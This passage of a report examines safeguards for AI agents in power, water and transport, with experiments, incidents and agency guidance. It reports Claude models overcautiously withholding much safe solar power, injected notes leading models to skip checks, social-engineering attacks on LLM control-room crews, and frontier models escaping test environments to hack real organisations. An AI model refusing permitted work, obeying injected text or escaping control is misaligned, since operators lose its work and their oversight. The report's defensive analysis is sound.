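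The 22% rejection rate for safe requests reflects Xia's deliberate choice to place every request close to the limit. Further from the limit, the meter check almost never rejects a safe request, so the independent gate could be reserved for close cases. "Unsafe" is also defined strictly here, since many of the unsafe requests would have exceeded the limit by less than half a percent. Among requests that exceeded it by more, the ordinary gate still approved 83% under attack, and the full gate approved none.

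Independent evidence takes time to collect. Rafy's gate usually needed less than a millisecond, whereas reading smart meters on demand takes minutes. That delay is acceptable for a solar export request but would be far too long for a controller that reacts to falling grid frequency.

### Attackers who know how the gate works

Xia then let the attacker study each gate and choose the attack that worked best against it. At first, the independent gate approved 87% of unsafe requests, because it still relied on the grid model to predict how much the voltage would rise, and false solar data could make that rise look small. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't change.

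After the fix, adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through the independent gate. An alternative design, which fed the same smart meter readings into the software that estimates voltages, let 78% through. The estimator averaged the true readings with the false ones, while the independent gate let a true reading override the estimate. Configuring the estimator to treat all solar data as unreliable reduced the share let through to 36%, but someone has to know beforehand which data to treat that way.

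Engineers should plan around the 20% figure if they expect a skilled attacker. Even that may be optimistic, since Xia searched a fixed set of attacks and a real attacker could find others. The 87% figure also shows how a true statement in an assurance case can mislead. An engineer could truthfully have written that the gate used independent meters, and the gate would still have lost almost all of its benefit through an input that nobody had thought to question.

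### Faults that call for different checks

Knowing the cause changes the choice of safeguard in Xia's experiment. Local networks carry power on three sets of wires called phases, and utilities' records sometimes list a customer or solar installation on the wrong phase. This error, which involves no attacker, makes the grid model predict a voltage rise in the wrong place.

If the solar data are false, querying the same devices again barely helps, while checking against smart meters works very well. If the phase label is wrong, the two checks perform about equally well (29% and 28%), because the solar devices report correct data and the smart meters' labels come from the same faulty records. The trial step doesn't help against false solar data, but it halves the unsafe approvals caused by wrong phase labels. A utility worried mainly about its records should therefore correct them and add the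 trial step before paying for an independent channel.

An engineer using the general threat lists wouldn't arrive at the distinction between a falsified reading and a wrong phase label. Both could go under data quality in CISA's list, and OWASP's agent list has no clear place for an honest mistake in a utility's records. The useful question is which data source is wrong and which others would be wrong with it. An engineer who couldn't answer that would do best to combine the smart meters with the trial step.

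### Claude models with and without the gate

Xia also gave the requests to three language models from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each could consult the estimate and the grid model, read smart meters and run a trial step, but it could also decide without checking.

The models did better than Xia expected. Across 174 unsafe requests with falsified solar data, none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit, while a simple script that relied on the estimate approved all of them. The models usually read the smart meters without being told to, found that the readings were too high, and reduced or refused the request. They were also overcautious with clean data, releasing only 68–76% of the solar power that was safe to release, whereas the script behind the independent gate released 96%.

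An injected note saying that no check was necessary made the models less reliable. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Wrong phase labels, which can occur without an attacker, caused five violations in 69 unsafe requests across the three models. Putting the gate's rules into the prompt did not clearly reduce these violations. Enforcing the gate outside the model prevented seven of the eight violations caused by the note and the labels, and caused no new ones.

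In another test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate themselves as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, even when the injected note was present. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 out of 164 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet. These differences could easily be chance. Nearly all the violations came from requests the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase labels.

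For these two models, a better gate would have prevented more harm than a stricter rule about using it. Enforcement may still be useful for other agents.

Compulsory checking reduced safe solar power by only 2 to 5 percentage points, a small loss for protection in case the next update makes the model less careful. Xia tested one family of models with tools designed for the study, and the attackers didn't adapt to the models' own checks.

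The enforced gate handled both the note and most of the phase errors. A utility that classified the note as prompt injection might have bought a text filter instead, which could not have detected those errors.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear control room

An attacker can also try to talk an agent into a mistake. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a nuclear control room in which one language model played all five crew roles, including a senior operator and an independent safety adviser. The attacker posed as an outside authority, a manager, a supplier or a helpful AI agent, and could send up to ten messages in a session, adjusting each to the crew's response. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, so scoring did not require anyone to judge whether the model's words sounded dangerous.

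The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Attacker's approach | Sessions | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming false authority | 31 | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Escalating gradually | 41 | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Creating urgency | 48 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
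| Extracting hidden information | 29 | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| **All** | **149** | **11.4%** | **8.7%** | **12.1%** | **11.4%** |

The overall rates are close, but the models failed in different sessions. Fifty attacks succeeded against at least one model, and none succeeded against all four. A utility could therefore choose safeguards based on the attacker's approach, but only once it knows which model it is using. A crew run by GPT-5.4-mini would need strong identity checks, while one run by Qwen might benefit more from a compulsory pause before urgent actions. These conclusions are tentative because the rates of 22.6% and 6.5% represent only seven and two sessions.

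Replaying old attacks probably understates the danger. When Lee and colleagues generated new attacks for each model, 23.7% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, although Claude had scored better in the replay. A utility could therefore have picked a different model depending on which test's results it read. The two sets of sessions weren't identical, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

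The safeguards also had uneven effects. Lee and colleagues could switch on ten layers of protection, including two-person checks, sender verification and limits on how often anyone could send messages. With all ten on, successful attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude. In the normal operating scenario, adding the safety adviser to all ten layers cut GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. The adviser was also a language model, and when Claude filled that role, it often approved requests from people who falsely claimed authority.

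Lee and colleagues suggest that some layers work only when the model writes its requests in a standard format, and that Claude more often used ordinary prose. If so, testing the layers with one model does little to predict how they will work with the next. They ran each configuration with a single random seed, so the largest differences need to be confirmed with more runs. The plant was a simplified text simulation with no real reactor physics.

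Since no attack defeated all four models, a panel that required unanimous approval would, in theory, have stopped all 50 successful attacks. But Lee and colleagues didn't run such a panel or measure how many sensible actions it would block. Using different models also doesn't solve Xia's problem, because all four could make the same mistake if they read the same false temperature.

### A water tank with a forecasting gate

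Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, tested an agent on recordings from SWaT, an experimental water treatment plant. When a forecasting model predicted that the water in a tank would rise too high, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed three ways to drain it. A software gate rejected proposals outside fixed limits, subtracted each remaining proposal's planned drainage from the forecast and chose the proposal with the lowest predicted peak.

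The system kept the tank below its threshold in five of 15 trials. Versions with two older kinds of forecasting model did so in four and two. The difference between five and four could easily be luck. Gopali and colleagues also report that no physically invalid action passed the gate. The gate's rules almost guarantee this, since they reject any proposal to add water or to drain it too fast.

The gate assumes that a drain will work as planned, so it couldn't detect a stuck valve. A more serious problem is that it couldn't distinguish a rising water level from a false reading. The researchers simulated attacks by changing the recorded water levels, and they describe two of the three attack types as faulty or corrupted sensor readings. Draining the tank is correct if it is really filling up, but if only the reading is too high, draining could empty a tank that was at a safe level. The gate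 uses the same sensor and checks only the highest predicted level, so it would count the needless draining as a success.

The cause matters here because a real rise in the level and a false one call for opposite actions. The agent can't determine which is happening from a threat category assigned months earlier. It could do so by checking another level sensor, and a low-level switch that stops the drain would limit the damage if both sensors were wrong.

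### A testbed for comparing configurations

These results all depend on the particular model, tools and plant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a system for varying such factors one at a time. The department's cybersecurity office developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for utilities, vendors and researchers. Users can change the prompt, tools or environment while keeping everything else fixed, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

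The July 2026 announcement gives no test results. But a utility could use the first feature to test for the problem that Lee and colleagues found, by changing the model while keeping its safeguards fixed and checking whether the safeguards still help. The second feature could show how wrong a line rating has to be before a gate becomes unsafe. Neither test requires a threat category, although a threat list could suggest which scenarios to try.

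### AI as the attacker

In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported a test of AI agents as attackers. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and they moved physical equipment. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security services for operational technology, and ExecutiveBiz reports that it has launched a product that lures attacking AI agents towards decoys. Academic researchers have begun to build their own tests on real industrial controllers, including *PLCBench* (2026). Treating AI agents as a category of attacker matters here because a utility that listed only threats to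 its own AI would miss an attack that works just as well against a plant with no AI. But the safeguards against such attacks are mostly familiar, such as separating the control network from the office network and fitting a float switch that no network command can override.

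## What incidents and deployed systems show

Attackers have used AI against real utilities, much as Booz Allen used AI agents in the laboratory. Examples of attacks on an operator's own AI agent are much harder to find, and no public report seems to describe one that operated a pump, breaker or railway signal. The table separates what has happened in the three sectors from what people know mainly from tests or other industries.

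| Threat | Public cases in power, water or transport | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers using AI | Yes, including an intrusion at a water utility | Laboratory attacks on industrial controllers |
| AI faults without an attacker | Yes, in driverless cars | Simulated grids |
| Manipulation by false input | Yes, in driverless cars | Simulated grids and a water tank |
| Hallucination | One possible case, an airline's chatbot | Common in office use of language models |
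| Supply-chain attack | Yes, in ordinary software; none known in an AI component | Compromised tools for office agents |
| Prompt injection | None known | Laboratory tests and flaws in office software |

Prompt injection may have no known cases partly because few operators run an agent that an attacker could use to cause physical harm.

### Deployed systems and their authority

In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator, CAISO, would pilot Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI. CAISO's engineers read notices of planned maintenance and enter the details into software that calculates the effect on the grid. Genie would scan the notices for them. OATI's product could eventually make some grid decisions, but people would still make them in the pilot as described. A missed notice could still do harm, because the engineers' calculation would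 then treat a line as in service when it was not.

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority tested a Google system on the subway from September 2024 to January 2025. Phones mounted on trains recorded sound and vibration, and software flagged places where the track might be damaged. Inspectors checked those places and could ask a language model about maintenance history and repair standards. The system found 92% of the defect locations that inspectors had identified, so it could not have replaced the inspectors.

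At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, the electricity company PG&E uses a language-model tool called Neutron to search millions of pages of technical documents. It runs on computers at the plant and has no role in operating the reactors.

All three systems advise people, and the main safeguard is that a person makes the decision. Driverless taxis have far more authority because they steer and brake without human approval. They use models built for driving, so their failures are only indirect evidence about language-model agents, but those failures show what can happen when AI acts in a public place.

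### Power: familiar weaknesses and a trusted update

In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms kept generating, but grid operators lost remote contact with them. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, found firewalls without multi-factor authentication and field equipment with default passwords. It also suspected that the attackers had used a language model to help write a data-wiping program, which they used against a manufacturer in the same campaign. If so, that part of the campaign was an AI-assisted attack, but the farms needed to replace default passwords whether or not the attackers used AI.

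In the sector's best-known supply-chain attack, which did not involve AI, attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' widely used network management software in 2020. NERC said the following year that about a quarter of the utilities sharing information with it had installed the affected software. Malicious code in an AI vendor's update could spread the same way. This kind of attack has already affected office agents. In September 2025, a tool that let agents send email began secretly copying every message to an outside address.

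### Water: Monterrey and Oldsmar

The clearest example of an AI-assisted attack on a utility took place in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the city's water and drainage utility and then tried to get into its operational technology. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to do most of the technical work.

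Claude identified a gateway between the two networks, and the attacker tried to guess its passwords. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, the guesses failed and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control equipment. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI had recognised the industrial systems and planned routes to them without being given any specialist background. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, but it also reported that the attempt failed.

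Many other attacks on water systems have no established link to AI. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that investigators suspected Iran-linked groups of the August 2026 attacks on US water utilities. *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (IntelFusions, 2026) summarises research showing that one such group, which targets industrial controllers, now runs AI tools on its own servers. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes laboratory evidence that Claude can help attack controllers used by water utilities. Neither finding shows that the group used AI in the August attacks.

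Sometimes it is unclear whether there was even an attacker. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the target level of sodium hydroxide, or lye, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and immediately changed it back. The county sheriff announced that an intruder had used the plant's remote-access software, and the FBI, CISA and the EPA issued a joint warning within a week.

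Two years later, the man who had been city manager at the time said an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. No AI was involved, but if an agent had changed the lye setting, investigators would likewise have to work out whether someone had hijacked it or it had made a mistake.

An engineer who relied on the 2021 account would have secured remote access first. That was sensible anyway, since the plant's staff reportedly shared a password, but it would not have prevented an operator's mistake. A controller that refused any setting above a few hundred parts per million would have blocked the change whether an intruder or an operator made it. Officials said that the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that acidity checks would have caught the problem before then.

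### Transport: when stopping helps and when it doesn't

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Waymo, another driverless taxi company, had almost the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened many of the city's traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests overwhelmed the staff. Cars waited in the road and added to the traffic, and the company suspended its service.

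The Waymo case is a warning about relying on human approval as a safeguard, because many requests can arrive at once. Ten people who each take 30 seconds to answer a request can clear 20 a minute, which is plenty on an ordinary day. If 100 cars send requests at the same time, the last one waits five minutes. A utility whose agents all requested approval after the same storm would have the same problem, so it should test its approval process with many simultaneous requests.

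In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco showed that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood, a simple manipulation that no password or text filter would have prevented.

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, Network Rail stopped trains over a bridge in Lancaster because a hoax picture online, probably generated by AI, showed severe damage. Staff found the bridge intact, and 32 services were late. Stopping the trains was the right response to uncertain evidence, although a camera on the bridge might have shortened the delay.

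In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear from the ruling whether a language model hallucinated the answer or a person wrote it incorrectly.

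### Classifying the cases

The next table classifies these cases under DHS's three categories and OWASP's list for agents. For cases that involved no AI, the table gives the category that would apply if an agent had been in the same position.

| Case | DHS, 2024 | OWASP, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms | Outside its scope, except for any malware written with AI | No entry |
| SolarWinds at utilities | No AI; otherwise an attack on AI | No agent; otherwise agentic supply chain |
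| Monterrey water utility | Attack that uses AI | No entry, since the attacker ran the AI |
| Oldsmar | No AI; otherwise an attack on AI or a design failure, depending on the cause | No agent; otherwise privilege abuse or no clear entry, depending on the cause |
| Cruise | Design failure | No clear entry; rogue agents is the closest |
| Waymo | Design failure | Cascading failures |
| Traffic cones | Attack on AI | No clear entry |
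| Lancaster bridge | Attack that uses AI | No entry |
| Air Canada | Design failure | No clear entry |

The lists differ most on Cruise, the only case here in which AI seriously worsened a person's injuries. It has an obvious category in DHS's list but not in OWASP's, which is mainly about attacks. OWASP's list also leaves out Monterrey because it covers the security of an organisation's own agents. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes Monterrey because the attackers used AI (*AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, 2026). A count of "AI incidents" therefore depends heavily on whether it includes attacks in which AI is only the attackers' tool.

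DHS's categories cover more of the cases but don't help much in choosing safeguards. The Cruise and Waymo incidents both count as design failures, yet the Cruise car should have stayed where it was and the Waymo cars needed to keep moving. An engineer would have to know what was happening on the road to choose between those responses.

### CISA's alert on AI attack tools

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to automate parts of a cyberattack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five of these frameworks, including ARTEX. The agency had responded to many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the techniques attackers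 use or the weaknesses they exploit.

Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German alerts also describe familiar attacks happening faster. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an unskilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

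The scale is harder to measure. CISA gives no figures for infrastructure, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). IntelFusions reports that researchers counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX, double the number a month earlier, but this is not a count of attacks, and some of the servers may belong to people testing their own defences.

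CISA's recommended actions are familiar too, and include taking equipment off the internet, installing updates, using multi-factor authentication, limiting permissions and separating networks. CISA also wants organisations to decide in advance who may take approved steps to contain an attack. An operator who already had good reasons to prioritise these measures does not need to replace them with a special category of defences against AI.

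However, speed and scale can still change a ranking. Suppose a utility faces ten serious break-in attempts a year. Multi-factor authentication would stop 60% of them, or six, and a night-time alarm that someone has to answer would stop 50%, or five. If AI triples the number of attempts, the two measures would stop 18 and 15, and their order stays the same. But if attackers also move so quickly that the alarm stops only 10% of attempts, it would stop three. Faster attacks mostly reduce the value of safeguards that depend on a person's reaction time, rather than those that block an attack automatically.

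Deciding in advance what can be disconnected matters especially for small utilities. In Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos imagines someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the supply. An engineer could work this out before an incident and write it down with very little effort.

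CISA's conclusion about techniques also leaves out a change in who can use them. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports security experts' view that the need for specialist knowledge had often discouraged hackers from attacking operational technology, and that AI lowers this barrier. The Monterrey case supports that view. A plant that had relied on its equipment being obscure has lost some protection, even if attackers use only old techniques.

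In the waterworks example, an intruder who reached the dosing controller directly would bypass the text filter, the record checks and the signed components, but not a dose limit that nobody could change over the network.

### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

US agencies have also issued advice on agents that cause trouble without an attacker directing them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

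NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) followed in October. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI.) The ten voluntary practices cover five stages:

- **Prepare**: build technical safeguards, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- **Detect**: monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors themselves.
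- **Respond**: collect and analyse evidence, and contain or shut down unwanted activity.
- **Recover**: check and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
- **Report**: coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

The agencies want developers to give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections and assume that it will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They also recommend drills, severity scores and outside auditors. Johnson notes that they warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent.

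The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, although the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. An infrastructure operator would need to adapt the advice on shutdown. A laboratory can usually stop a test without hurting anyone, but a waterworks that shuts down its agent must know what will control chlorine dosing in its place.

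The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or security measures. Moving physical equipment without authorisation can count. An event doesn't count if its primary cause is prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model, because the agencies treat an attacker's instructions as instructions. If an agent closes a breaker against the operator's rules, whether that is a control incident therefore depends on its cause, which might take months to establish, as Oldsmar shows.

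The agencies also define near-misses, which could be very useful to engineers. For example, if a dose limit blocked a dangerous proposal from an agent acting outside its instructions, nobody would be hurt, but engineers would learn that the agent can fail and that the limit works.

### What incident reports need to record

A useful report would state whether AI was the attacker's tool, the target or the source of the fault. Investigators would also need to record:

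- the agent's permissions, the model version and the data it had read
- what the agent proposed, who approved it and which command reached the equipment
- the state of the plant, and any harm that followed or nearly followed
- which safeguards worked, failed or were missing
- how sure they are of the cause, with a way to correct it later

To turn these reports into frequencies, analysts also need to know how much operators use their agents. Five unsafe proposals out of 100 is a rate of 5%, but five out of 10,000 is 0.05%. Analysts can't tell which rate applies from an incident database that records only the unsafe proposals.

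US reporting falls well short of this. Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. A rule that would require reports of qualifying critical infrastructure incidents within 72 hours has been under White House review since 1 October 2026.

Organizations use CISA's revised cyber incident form, introduced in November, to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. The form uses terms from ATT&CK. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that consistent terms make it easier to compare reports and connect related attacks. But an AI agent's hallucination that endangers a repair crew fits none of those four types. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its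 *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas that still need work.

Even compulsory reports can be incomplete. US law requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Transport also looks worse than power and water because of these reporting rules and because its failures are more visible. A stalled driverless taxi blocks a public street, while a bad recommendation in a control room may never become public.

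Many AI failures may also be recorded under other causes. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* points out that an agent doing harm can look just like one doing its job until the result is apparent. If an operator followed an agent's false advice and closed a breaker, the company might record a human error. If a hijacked agent set a pump too high, a technician might blame the pump's controller and replace it.

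Too few agents have been deployed for an absence of incidents to be reassuring. If twenty utilities each ran an agent for a year and saw no successful prompt injections, and would have noticed any that occurred, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 a year at each utility (at 95% confidence), which is more than the 0.1 assumed for the waterworks.
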